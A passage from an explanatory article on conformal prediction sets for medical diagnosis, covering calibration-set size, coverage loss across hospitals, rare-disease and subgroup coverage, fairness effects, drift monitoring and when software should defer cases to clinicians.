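The size of this risk can be calculated exactly if no two scores are tied. Replace each calibration score by the share of all patients who would score lower. These shares behave like n random numbers between 0 and 1, and real coverage is the share that belongs to the threshold. With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, so coverage varies like the 18th smallest of 19 random numbers. In general, Angelopoulos and Bates give its distribution as

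Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1)α rounded down.

If (n + 1)α is a whole number, the mean is exactly 1 − α. The variance is then α(1 − α)/(n + 2), the value given in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). For a 90% target, the formula gives these results:

| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 90% | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
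|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5 points | 42% | 20% |
| 99 | 3.0 points | 46% | 6% |
| 999 | 0.95 points | 49% | almost 0 |

Even with 999 calibration cases, coverage falls below the target nearly half the time, though rarely by much. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the usual guarantee controls only the average coverage across calibration sets, while the lower tail of that distribution shows how often a calibration set gives poor coverage. Halving the spread in coverage takes about four times as many patients. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

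### Are small calibration sets good enough for medicine?

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, a point its advocates often make. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, published in December 2025, argues that this point is misleading because hospitals can't keep recalibrating on fresh data.

In the paper's experiment, a classifier sorted microscope images of colon tissue into nine types. The team trained the classifier on 10,000 images, drew many calibration sets of 10, 50 or 200 from the rest, and measured the coverage each set gave on further images. Average coverage was above 90% at every size, as expected from the theory, but 19% of the sets with 10 images gave coverage below 85%. None of the sets with 200 images fell that low, although the Beta formula predicts that 1% to 2% of sets that size will.

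The experiment confirms a known formula. Few designers would calibrate a nine-label classifier on 10 images, but calibration sets that small are more likely when a designer calibrates separately for each rare disease.

The critique accepts conformal prediction but recommends using large enough calibration sets and relying on guarantees that apply to the particular set a hospital has. Vladimir Vovk derived one such guarantee in 2012, which gives the probability that a calibration set will provide at least a certain coverage. According to the critique, this guarantee is informative only when the calibration set is very large.

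Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) offer a more optimistic view in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, although they write about engineering and were not replying to the critique. Their method lets the designer choose a minimum coverage and a confidence level, such as 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. The Beta distribution then determines which calibration score to use as the threshold.

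Requiring 95% confidence makes the sets larger. With 99 calibration cases, the threshold becomes the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which raises it from 0.85 to 0.95 in the earlier worked example. Patient A's set grows from one diagnosis to two, and patient B's grows from three to all four. With 999 cases, the threshold moves only from the 900th score to about the 915th, so the sets grow much less. With fewer than 29 cases, even the highest calibration score is too low a threshold, so every set has to list every diagnosis.

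A hospital with about a thousand labelled cases can get a guarantee that holds for a single calibration set, but a hospital with twenty cannot. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues point out that the designer can also accept a lower minimum coverage, or less confidence of reaching it, which gives smaller prediction sets and a guarantee that the data support.

### Other hospitals, scanners and patients

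Even a very large calibration set can't guarantee coverage if new patients differ from those in it. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) showed this in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, first presented at a 2023 workshop. They trained classifiers to detect tumours in tissue images from three clinics and calibrated them on 1,000 images. Coverage met its target on new images from the same clinics but not on images from two other clinics.

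The guarantee also failed when they kept the same clinics but changed the proportion of tumour images. Suppose a system's sets contain the right label for 94% of patients without a tumour and 54% of patients with one. If 10% of patients have tumours, overall coverage is 90%. At a referral centre where 40% have them, it is 78%, even though the scanner, software and appearance of the disease are the same. Mehrtens and colleagues warn that designers can easily overlook this kind of shift.

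Recent tests show how much coverage can drop. Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, used photographs from one Indian hospital to train classifiers to grade diabetic eye disease. They calibrated the classifiers on 366 other photographs from the same hospital, then tested them on 455 from another Indian eye clinic. This table shows the results for a 90% coverage target.

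| Classifier and method | Coverage, same hospital | Coverage, other clinic | Average set size, same hospital | Average set size, other clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, basic | 90.5% | 65.7% | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| EfficientNet-B0, APS | 92.8% | 71.0% | 1.36 | 1.65 |
| ResNet-50, basic | 91.7% | 68.4% | 1.33 | 1.66 |
| ResNet-50, APS | 95.4% | 81.4% | 1.66 | 2.34 |

With 366 calibration images, random sampling gives coverage a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points, so it can't explain these drops. The cameras differed, and severe disease made up about 18% of the other clinic's images but only 5% of the training images. The effects of these two differences can't be separated in this study. In a separate test using French photographs, a third classifier's coverage with APS fell from 92.0% to 63.2%.

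The fall was smaller in a study of skin lesions. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI*, calibrated a four-diagnosis system on images taken with a dermatoscope (a magnifying skin camera) and tested it on smartphone photographs. Coverage fell from 90.4% to 84.2%. Basal cell carcinoma rose from 5% of cases to 61%, but the team had set a separate threshold for each diagnosis, which should protect coverage against a change in prevalence alone. The loss therefore suggests that lesions with the same diagnosis also looked different in the smartphone photographs.

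*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports five kidney-disease models with coverage between 80% and 98% on data like their own, but below 25% for all five on a demonstration dataset from another hospital. The paper calls this a stress test. The two groups of patients were so different that the result shows how badly coverage can fail rather than what a typical hospital should expect.

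Coverage doesn't always fall. *Posterior Communicating Artery Aneurysm Microsurgery* applied an unchanged threshold to patients who had brain aneurysm surgery in a later period, and coverage was 91% to 93% for three outcomes. With about 120 patients, the true coverage could be several points lower, but there is no sign of a large drop.

Good coverage across many hospitals combined can hide failures at individual ones. If coverage is 96% at one hospital and 84% at another of the same size, the combined figure is 90%. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of cancellation in predictions of intensive care deaths, using 106,488 records from 82 hospitals. Setting separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement on record brought coverage closer to the target in the combined data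 for all three models tested. When each hospital was evaluated separately, the improvement shrank for all three models and became a loss for one. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor for coverage figures for each site.

### Why longer sets are a poor alarm

An unfamiliar image sometimes produces a long set, which can warn the clinician that the prediction is unreliable, but this doesn't always happen. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, blurred and frosted photographs had much longer sets than ordinary ones. But set size depends on the classifier's scores, and a classifier can give a wrong diagnosis a high score when an image is unlike any it has learned from. Softmax scores only rate the listed diagnoses relative to one another, so one score can be high even when none of the diagnoses fits. If glare on a smartphone photograph leads the classifier to give "benign mole" a score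 of 0.97, the set will contain only that diagnosis.

In the study by Hasan and colleagues, the basic method with EfficientNet-B0 missed the correct grade for about 10 in 100 patients at the original hospital and 34 in 100 at the other clinic. The sets at the other clinic contained only about 19 more grades in total per 100 patients. Clinicians there would have had little chance of noticing that the sets were longer, since they had never seen the ones from the original hospital.

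Shakir and colleagues tested whether set size could identify cases the classifier got wrong. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a misclassified case has a larger set than a correctly classified one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Set size scored 0.62 on the original kind of image and 0.56 on smartphone photographs, while the classifier's own confidence scored 0.82 and 0.70. Sets with a single diagnosis became less common on the smartphone photographs, as they should, but the remaining ones were right only 65% of the time, compared with 90% on the original kind of image.

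Even when sets get longer on unfamiliar data, they may still miss the correct answer too often. *Three Applications of Conformal Prediction for Rating Breast Density in Mammography* (2022) found that sets for another institution's mammograms were larger but still missed the correct rating more often. Although a long set is a reason for caution, a short one is not evidence that the case resembles the data used to develop the system. Some pathology systems use a separate test, described in a later section, to reject unfamiliar slides.

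### Recalibrating and reweighting

The most reliable remedy is to recalibrate on data from local patients. When Mehrtens and colleagues recalibrated on 1,000 images from the unfamiliar clinics, coverage returned to its target. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports a similar recovery after recalibration on 1,000 blood-cell images from an outside collection, with coverage on another 1,000 of 90.2% for a 90% target and 94.6% for a 95% target.

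Recalibration doesn't make the classifier better at recognising disease, so the sets usually have to grow. In the blood-cell study, with a 95% target, 6.4% of the outside images got sets with two or more labels, while none of the original test images did. The main difficulty is collecting labels, since a clinic that confirms 20 diagnoses a week needs almost a year to collect 1,000 and may have replaced its scanner by then. Mehrtens and colleagues say that recalibrating for every new setting could be "a very large burden" and question whether such data would be better used to improve the classifier.

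A designer can try to reuse the old calibration cases by giving more weight to those that resemble the new hospital's patients. Suppose 20 of 100 calibration patients are over 70, but 60% of the new hospital's patients are. Each older patient then counts three times and each younger one counts half. The threshold is the score that covers the required share of the total weight. This method requires data on the new patients' characteristics, such as age, but not their diagnoses. If the hospitals differ in disease prevalence, the designer can weight by diagnosis instead, perhaps using rates from past records, as Mehrtens and colleagues suggest.

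Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. By a standard approximation, the 100 weighted patients in this example are only as informative as 50 unweighted ones, so coverage depends more on which patients happen to be in the set. Weighting by age also assumes that patients of the same age are otherwise alike at both hospitals, and it can't correct for a type of image missing from the calibration set. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, sets calibrated on other groups of patients reached only 84.7% coverage against a 95% target, with or without weighting.

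### Updating when diagnoses arrive late

Software can also adjust its sets continually as true diagnoses come in. The standard method, adaptive conformal inference, replaces the fixed error rate α with a working rate that changes after each patient:

new rate = old rate + γ × (α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the set omitted the true diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and γ is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes later sets larger. A correct set raises it by 0.001. One miss and nine correct sets cancel out, so the long-run error rate settles near 10% even without exchangeability. This is an average over time, and coverage can still be poor for weeks after a sudden change.

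The method assumes that the software receives each patient's true diagnosis before it processes the next patient. If biopsy results take two weeks and the software handles 20 patients a day, it will issue about 280 sets before it can use the first result from a new scanner. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse this problem for a fixed delay of τ cases. The updates then split into τ sequences, each updated by only one case in every τ. Long-run coverage is still guaranteed, but the guarantee loosens as the delay grows.

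One proposal is to judge a delay by comparing it with how long past errors remain informative. If a hospital uses a new scanner for years, a two-week delay matters little. If a faulty batch of tissue stain lasts one week, the same delay means the correction arrives after the batch is gone and enlarges the prediction sets for normal slides. In simulations of forecasting, the ratio of these two times predicted performance well for one kind of gradual change and less well for two others. The ratio isn't defined for a single abrupt change, such as a scanner replacement.

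Delay can also make the software overcorrect, because the software issues many predictions before the effect of an adjustment is visible, as *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes. Some diagnoses never arrive. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) studies systems that lose part of the feedback because they can't track every case until its outcome is known.

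In a hospital, the missing outcomes are unlikely to be a random sample, and the most dangerous errors could be the least likely to be recorded. If a set omits melanoma and the doctor sends the patient home without a biopsy, the software may never receive the correct diagnosis, so the error would not lead it to enlarge its later sets.

### Monitoring for failure

Monitoring is meant to alert staff when the guarantee no longer holds. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on betting. For each new patient with a known diagnosis, the software calculates roughly what share of calibration scores exceed the patient's. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed, but low shares become more common if the classifier is getting worse.

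An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the next share will be low. In one version of the bet, a share of 0.05 multiplies the gambler's money by 1.45, and a share of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. As long as nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. A hospital that sounds the alarm at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever getting a false alarm, however long it keeps watching.

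WATCH adapts to mild changes by weighting the calibration cases, which avoids needless alarms. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. WATCH raises no alarm when the patient population shifts towards young adults, whom the model already predicts well, but it does when patients are much older than those in the training data. It also raises an alarm when a new microbe is especially severe in children, even though the patients' ages haven't changed. A second monitor, which tracks only patients' characteristics, helps staff tell these two causes of alarm apart.

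Late diagnoses delay the alarm and can also invalidate its limit on false alarms. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves for a similar betting monitor that the limit still holds if the delays are unrelated to the outcomes. In medicine, they are often related. A biopsy may confirm a cancer within days, while doctors may need a year of follow-up to be confident that a lesion is harmless.

Monitoring only the incoming scans and records avoids the wait, but it can't show whether coverage has fallen. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested two such detectors on business data from the COVID-19 period. Both detected a shift in every task, while coverage ranged from 12% to 100%, so an alarm is only a reason to check coverage.

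The simplest check is to count the recent patients whose prediction set omitted their true diagnosis. At the 65.7% coverage that Hasan and colleagues measured, an audit of 100 patients would find about 34 such misses, far more than the 10 expected at 90% coverage. At the 84.2% that Shakir and colleagues measured, it would find about 16. About 4% of audits would find 16 or more even if true coverage were 90%, so the hospital would need a larger sample to be sure. It should also choose the patients before checking who has a confirmed diagnosis, then have experts establish the diagnosis for those who don't. Otherwise the audit would leave out patients sent home because of a faulty set.

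## Which diseases and patients do sets fail most often?

Prediction sets tend to fail most often for rare diseases and for patient groups for whom the classifier is less accurate. A hospital can meet its coverage target and still have most of its misses in one disease.

### How 90% coverage can hide a disease

Prediction sets can meet a 90% coverage target while missing every case of a rare disease. Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients have a common disease and 50 have a rare one. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 900 patients with the common disease and none with the rare one, coverage is 900/1,000, or 90%.

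Coverage by disease, also called class-conditional coverage, reveals the problem. It is the share of patients with a given disease whose sets include that disease, so here it is 94.7% for the common disease and 0% for the rare one. Marginal coverage weights these figures by how common each disease is:

0.95 × 94.7% + 0.05 × 0% = 90%.

A system can meet a 90% coverage target even if its sets never include a disease that makes up less than 10% of cases. On a long list of diagnoses, nearly every disease could fall below that share.

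Prediction sets mainly miss rare diseases because a classifier trained on few examples of a disease usually gives it low scores. If a set includes only diagnoses given a probability of at least 0.15, and the classifier typically gives a rare disease 0.05 in patients who have it, their sets will usually omit it. Mehrtens and colleagues found this pattern in a collection of skin-lesion images. Coverage met its target overall and exceeded it for ordinary moles, but fell short for every other class, including melanoma.

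Coverage can differ between classes even when there are only two. In a test on chest X-rays, *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports overall coverage of 90.0%, with 92.0% for one class and 84.2% for the other. These figures imply that the class with lower coverage made up about a quarter of the images.

### Separate thresholds and very large sets

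A designer can fix this by calibrating each disease separately, computing its threshold only from the calibration patients who have it. The software then compares each candidate diagnosis with that disease's threshold. The usual guarantee applies within each disease, so average coverage is at least 90% for the rare disease too.

Guaranteeing coverage separately for each diagnosis is practical when there are few diagnoses and many cases. *Radiomics-Based Thyroid Nodule Classification with Label-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2026) does this for benign and malignant nodules, using 4,000 ultrasound images. The method trains the classifier several times, each time holding out a different part of the data, so every image can be used for calibration.

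With rare diseases, separate thresholds for each disease can make the sets very large. If the classifier gives a disease a probability of only 0.01 in many patients who have it, its threshold must be low enough to include it at 0.01, which also adds it to the sets of many patients who have something else. At a 90% target, a disease with fewer than nine calibration cases has no usable threshold, so it enters every patient's set. If 40 diseases have that few cases, every set contains at least those 40.

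Calibrating by patient group, such as age or skin tone, instead applies a group's threshold to all the diagnoses, so the software needs each patient's group as an input. If a group has only eight calibration patients, its members get sets that list every diagnosis, while other patients' sets are unaffected. With nine, the software can calculate a threshold, but the group's actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

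Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, tested prediction sets on images of four types of breast tissue. Ordinary conformal sets had 89% overall coverage, but coverage for the individual types differed from the 90% target by an average of 16 points. The strictest method for protecting coverage for each type raised overall coverage to 97%, but its sets included an average of 3.87 of the four types, so a pathologist would learn almost nothing from them.

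The paper's method learns a few typical patterns of scores and treats each case as a mixture of them, so that cases with similar errors share calibration data. Its sets averaged 2.22 tissue types, and the average difference from the 90% coverage target fell to 6 percentage points. The method guarantees 90% coverage on average across all cases (marginal coverage), but not for each tissue type.

### A compromise for long lists

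Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) studied a more extreme version of the problem in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*. A long-tailed dataset has a few common classes and many rare ones, as lists of diseases often do. The paper uses photographs of plants and animals, not clinical images. This table shows its results for 1,081 plant species with a 90% target.

| Method | Average set size | Species with coverage of 50% or less |
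|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| A separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |
| One threshold, scores adjusted for prevalence | 2.57 | 180 |

The counts of poorly covered species are rough because 69% of species had fewer than ten test photographs. But the difference between 1.57 and 780 labels is far too large to be caused by small samples.

The adjusted method divides the classifier's probability for each class by that class's share of the training data. Suppose a patient has a probability of 0.60 for a disease that makes up 50% of training cases and 0.05 for one that makes up 0.5%. The adjusted scores are 1.2 and 10, so the rare disease enters the set first. The rare disease is still unlikely, but it is ten times as likely for this patient as for the average patient in the training data.

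This adjustment is meant to increase macro-coverage, the plain average of coverage across classes, in which a rare disease counts as much as a common one. In the example with 1,000 patients, macro-coverage is 47%. Ding and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are correct, no other method gives higher macro-coverage for the same average set size. Calibration still guarantees marginal coverage, but coverage for a particular class is not guaranteed, and it remained at 50% or less for 180 species.

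A second method blends each class's own threshold with the shared one:

threshold = τ × own threshold + (1 − τ) × shared threshold.

The plant sets averaged 780 species with τ = 1 but 7.6 with τ = 0.99. Rare species have such loose thresholds that they enter sets even when their predicted probabilities are close to zero, and a slight tightening excludes most of them. Blending lowers the proven marginal coverage guarantee from 90% to 80%, although measured coverage stayed near 90%.

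The designer can also give some classes more weight. When the team did this for 33 at-risk plant species, coverage of those species improved, average set size grew slightly, and coverage of the other species did not noticeably change. Designers of medical systems could give dangerous diseases more weight in the same way.

The team simulated two kinds of user to estimate how the sets would affect decisions. An expert always picks the right label if the set contains it, so only coverage matters. A guesser picks a label from the set at random, so a set of five gives at most a one-in-five chance of being right. The team also simulated mixtures of the two. Separate thresholds worked well only when the user was mostly an expert. The prevalence-adjusted sets worked well for every mixture, and their worst results for individual species were better than those of ordinary sets. The simulation involved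 no real users and ignored the effort of reading a set, even one with 780 labels.

### Coverage across skin tones

Using 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions, Lu and colleagues built APS and RAPS sets with one threshold for everyone, then with a separate threshold for each skin type. Most of the photographs were labelled with a Fitzpatrick skin type, which ranges from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). The table shows the disparities between skin types at a 90% coverage target.

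| Method | Disparity in coverage, in percentage points | Disparity in set size, in labels |
|---|---|---|
| APS, one threshold | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| APS, threshold for each skin type | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| RAPS, one threshold | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| RAPS, threshold for each skin type | 2.2 | 9.1 |

Separate thresholds barely changed the disparity in coverage, which was already small, but more than doubled the disparity in set size. At a 50% target, where coverage had varied more, the coverage disparity fell from 5.7 to 3.9 points with RAPS, and the disparity in set size roughly doubled. The team describes its measure as the average difference between pairs of skin types, but the printed formula divides by the number of types instead of the number of pairs. With six types, the true averages would be 2.5 times smaller. This doesn't affect the comparison between methods.

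Types 1 and 6 got the largest sets. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because type 1 had more malignant conditions (15.4% of photographs, compared with 9.6% for type 6) and type 6 made up only about 4% of the dataset. They see the larger sets as a better description of the model's uncertainty for these patients, which is reasonable. But the extra uncertainty for type 6 probably comes partly from a shortage of photographs, and clinicians treating those patients would have to read longer lists.

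Protecting every combination of skin type and condition would be much harder. There are 684 combinations, and the whole dataset averages only 24 photographs for each, including those the designer would use for training.

A more recent study of skin lesions provides less evidence about fairness than its title suggests. In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) built prediction sets with an 80% coverage target, using a Google model trained on dermatology images. They tested the sets on ISIC 2019, whose images come mostly from white patients, and on images from Asian patients at the Asan Medical Centre. Most ISIC sets contained one or two labels, while most Asan sets contained several.

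Observed coverage matched expected coverage in each dataset as a whole, but the study does not report coverage separately by age or sex. It reports only how often the true diagnosis was one of the two most probable labels in the set. For ISIC, this was 80% to 100% for each diagnosis across both sexes and three age bands, so groups could differ by as much as 20 points. The figures for the Asan images were lower, around 70% to 90%, but this can't be attributed to ethnicity because that dataset had 12 diagnoses instead of 8 and came from a different source.

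In one of the study's examples, a patient had a dermatofibroma, a harmless skin growth that accounted for only 239 of the 23,254 ISIC images used. The prediction set left it out and listed three other diagnoses.

### Equal coverage can make help less equal

Even if coverage is equal across groups, people may make better decisions for some groups than for others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, by Cresswell and colleagues, tested this with the three tasks described earlier, which used photographs, biographies and voice recordings. The people being judged were grouped by apparent age in the photograph task and by gender in the other two.

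For each task, 50 participants had no help, 50 saw ordinary conformal sets, 50 saw the sets without a conformal guarantee, and 50 saw sets with a separate threshold for each group, to equalise coverage. Each participant judged 50 cases after 20 practice cases. The team predicted in advance that sets would help with some groups more than others, and that equalising coverage would widen the difference.

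To measure the difference, the team calculated how much the sets raised each group's odds of a correct answer (the odds ratio), adjusting for case difficulty. It then divided the largest ratio by the smallest, so a result of 1 means equal benefit. In this table, "ordinary" means one threshold for everyone and "equalised" means a separate threshold for each group.

| Task | Largest coverage gap, ordinary → equalised | Largest gap in average set size, ordinary → equalised | Ratio of benefits, ordinary → equalised |
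|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11.4 → 2.6 points | 0.75 → 3.16 labels | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Biographies | 2.7 → 0.0 points | 0.03 → 0.43 labels | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Voices | 3.9 → 0.6 points | 0.07 → 0.71 labels | 1.01 → 1.28 |

Equalising coverage across groups made the benefits less equal on all three tasks. The proposed explanation is that it changes the size of the sets. If the model is less accurate for one group, raising that group's coverage requires adding labels to its sets, while the easier group's sets can shrink. People do best with short sets, especially singletons, so they improve most on the group for which the model is already more accurate.

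For some groups, equalised sets also improved accuracy less than ordinary sets did. Ordinary sets raised the odds of recognising the emotion in a man's voice by 36%, but equalised sets raised them by only 12%. For photographs of older people, ordinary sets raised the estimated odds of a correct answer by 8%, while equalised sets lowered them by 9%. Neither estimate was statistically significant, so it isn't clear that equalised sets were worse than no help for these photographs.

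The evidence suggests that equalising coverage increases inequality, but it isn't conclusive. The team didn't report a significance test for the change in the ratio of benefits. If equalising coverage had no effect and inequality were equally likely to rise or fall in each task, it would rise in all three one time in eight. The ratio also tends to be above 1 by chance, because it always compares the group that did best with the group that did worst.

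Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set size instead, but their experiment had no condition designed to do that. They base the recommendation on a correlation across tasks and methods, which has a clear exception. On biographies, the sets without a conformal guarantee differed in size by only 0.01 labels between women and men, yet their ratio of benefits was 1.34, the highest for that task, so nearly equal set sizes were not enough to make the benefits equal.

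Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), including two of the same researchers, tested the recommendation more widely in *Beyond Procedure*, using language models in place of people. Across five conformal methods and four tasks, benefits tended to be more equal when groups had similar set sizes, and less equal when they had similar coverage. The models reproduced the order found with people but not the size of the effects. In the voice task with equalised coverage, one group benefited 28% more than the other when people made the decisions and 79% more when a language model did. Liu and colleagues present the simulation as a cheap first check that does not replace experiments with people.

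They recommend grouping labels of similar difficulty and giving each group its own threshold, which applies to every patient regardless of age, race or gender. This gave a good balance between accuracy and equal benefit. Clinics also wouldn't need to record a patient's race or skin type to choose a threshold.

### Which goal suits medicine?

Making sets the same size across patient groups can be dangerous if a designer does it by shortening sets. Suppose the classifier needs an average of three diagnoses to reach 90% coverage for one group and six for another. Cutting the second group's sets to three might reduce its coverage to 75%, so the sets would omit the right diagnosis for 25 patients in 100 instead of 10. If doctors treat an omission as ruling out cancer, they would miss more cancers in the group that the classifier already serves worse. Lengthening the first group's sets to six instead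 would give doctors more to read without helping the second group.

For ruling out dangerous diseases, adequate coverage in every group should therefore come first. Set size matters more when the clinician has to choose one diagnosis quickly. Its importance also depends on who reads the set, as the simulated users of Ding and colleagues show. With 90% coverage for both groups, an expert who always recognises the right diagnosis when it is in the set would be correct for 90% of patients in each. Someone guessing at random from sets of three diagnoses for one group and six for the other would be correct for 30% and 15%. Specialists are probably closer to the expert than members of the public are, but they can't always pick the right diagnosis from a list, as shown by the radiologists who repeated GPT-4's wrong first suggestions. Nobody appears to have repeated the disparate-impact experiment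 with clinicians.

A sensible policy would set a minimum coverage for each dangerous disease and each patient group, then compare set sizes and clinicians' accuracy across groups. If one group needs much larger sets to reach the same coverage, the classifier is less informative for that group. Changing the thresholds can't make it more informative, but training on more cases from the group might.

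These comparisons can mislead because a group's average depends on its mix of cases. Suppose 90% of the women at a clinic have routine cases, with sets averaging 2 diagnoses, and 10% have complex cases, with sets averaging 6. Half of the men have routine cases, with sets averaging 1.5, and half have complex cases, with sets averaging 5. Women's sets are shorter overall (2.4 diagnoses, compared with 3.25 for men), although they are longer for both kinds of case. Average coverage can also mislead, since it could be 90% for women overall but 95% for those with routine cases and 45% for those with complex ones.

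In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) address both problems. They reweight the groups so they have a similar mix of cases before comparing set sizes. They also adjust the scores to narrow gaps within smaller subgroups, while keeping the coverage guarantee for each larger group. A hospital still has to decide which subgroups to examine, and it needs enough patients in each. If a disease affects 1 in 200 patients, an audit of 1,000 would include about five people with it.

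## When is it better to hand over the case than to show a set?

When a case is uncertain, software can abstain and leave it to a clinician instead of showing a set. Researchers also call this selective prediction or deferral. Software can also follow a mixed rule, reporting the diagnosis when the set contains only one and sending all other cases for full review. The choice affects how much work clinicians have and which mistakes they make.

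### What abstention leaves out

The simplest abstention rule weighs the harm of a wrong diagnosis against the burden of a review. If a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad as a review, the software should refer a case whenever its top diagnosis has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Suppose one patient has a probability of 0.48 for pneumonia, 0.48 for pulmonary embolism and 0.02 for each of two other conditions, while another has 0.25 for each of the four. The rule refers both patients with the same message. Prediction sets would distinguish them by listing two diagnoses for the first and all four for the second.

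This advantage disappears when there are only two labels, because a set that contains both tells the clinician no more than an abstention would.

A mixed rule can also use the set without showing it to anyone. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a method that accepts a diagnosis when it is the only one in the set and uses larger sets to choose a reviewer. For the set {melanoma, benign mole}, the software looks up how often each expert has told those two apart and picks the best, even if a colleague is more accurate across all skin conditions. On skin-lesion images, this method beat several trained referral methods with two of the three classifiers tested. The experts were simulated, so the result is weak evidence about real dermatologists.

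The right response to an empty set depends on the method that produced it. With the basic threshold method, an empty set usually means that the case is ambiguous, so Bary and colleagues refer it. With APS or RAPS, it usually means that the model is extremely confident, so they accept the top label.

### The review load on a day of 200 cases

The table shows invented but plausible figures for a department with 200 cases a day. Confirming a set with one diagnosis takes one minute and a full review takes six, so fully reviewing all 200 cases would take 1,200 minutes.

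| Error rate (α) | Singletons | Cases for full review | Wrong singletons | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 140 | 60 | 14 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 110 | 90 | 6 | 650 |
| 0.01 | 60 | 140 | 1 | 900 |

At α = 0.10, the mixed rule saves more than half of the review time, but 14 patients get a single wrong diagnosis, which the clinician has only a minute to notice. Lowering α to 0.01 avoids 13 of those errors but adds 80 full reviews. If α is very low, nearly every set has several labels, and the department again has to review almost every case in full.

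The load also varies from day to day. If each case independently has a 30% chance of referral, the department will usually have between 47 and 73 full reviews a day, so staffing for the average of 60 would leave a backlog on many days. A new scanner could raise the number much further.

### A mixed rule in breast screening

German breast screening is a large example of a mixed rule in ordinary use, although its software applies cut-offs to a risk score instead of building conformal sets. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The software tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and gave no advice on the other 42%. When an examination was tagged as highly suspicious, the software showed an alert only if the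 radiologist had first judged the images to be normal.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests either way. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the study was not randomised, but the team adjusted for differences between radiologists and for the AI's own predictions.

The time saved was modest because radiologists still read the examinations tagged as normal. These took 39 seconds on average, and the rest took 67. On a day of 200 examinations, the 113 tagged as normal would take about 73 minutes, which radiologists would save by leaving them unread, and the other 87 would take 97 minutes. But the screening process found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the AI group, or about 1 in 7,700, and leaving those examinations unread would have missed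 them. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI.

Dividing cases between an AI and a clinician can help even when the AI is less accurate than the clinician. In an earlier simulation, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI alone had a sensitivity 2.6 percentage points lower than a radiologist's and a specificity (the share of healthy women it cleared) 2.0 points lower. When the AI decided only the 63% of examinations it was most confident about and the radiologist decided the rest, sensitivity was 2.6 points higher and specificity 1.0 point higher than with the radiologist alone.

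Simulations like this reuse decisions that clinicians made without AI. They assume that clinicians who know the AI has abstained will judge a case as they would without AI.

### What clinicians do when the AI abstains

*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. About three quarters were physicians, and most of the others were physician assistants or nurse practitioners. The clinicians read the records of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each contributing, and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none.

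Each clinician first diagnosed three patients without AI, then six with it. The AI gave a separate score for each condition. The team randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to use a version that withheld some of them. When this version withheld a score, it displayed "the model defers to you" and usually still showed the patient's other scores.

The team chose in advance which 28 of the 135 predictions for 45 patients to withhold, and nearly all of them were wrong (average accuracy 10%). This separates how clinicians react to withheld predictions from how well a method chooses which to withhold. But real software can't reliably identify its wrong predictions. It would withhold some good predictions and show some wrong ones made with high confidence, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

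The table shows results for those 28 predictions.

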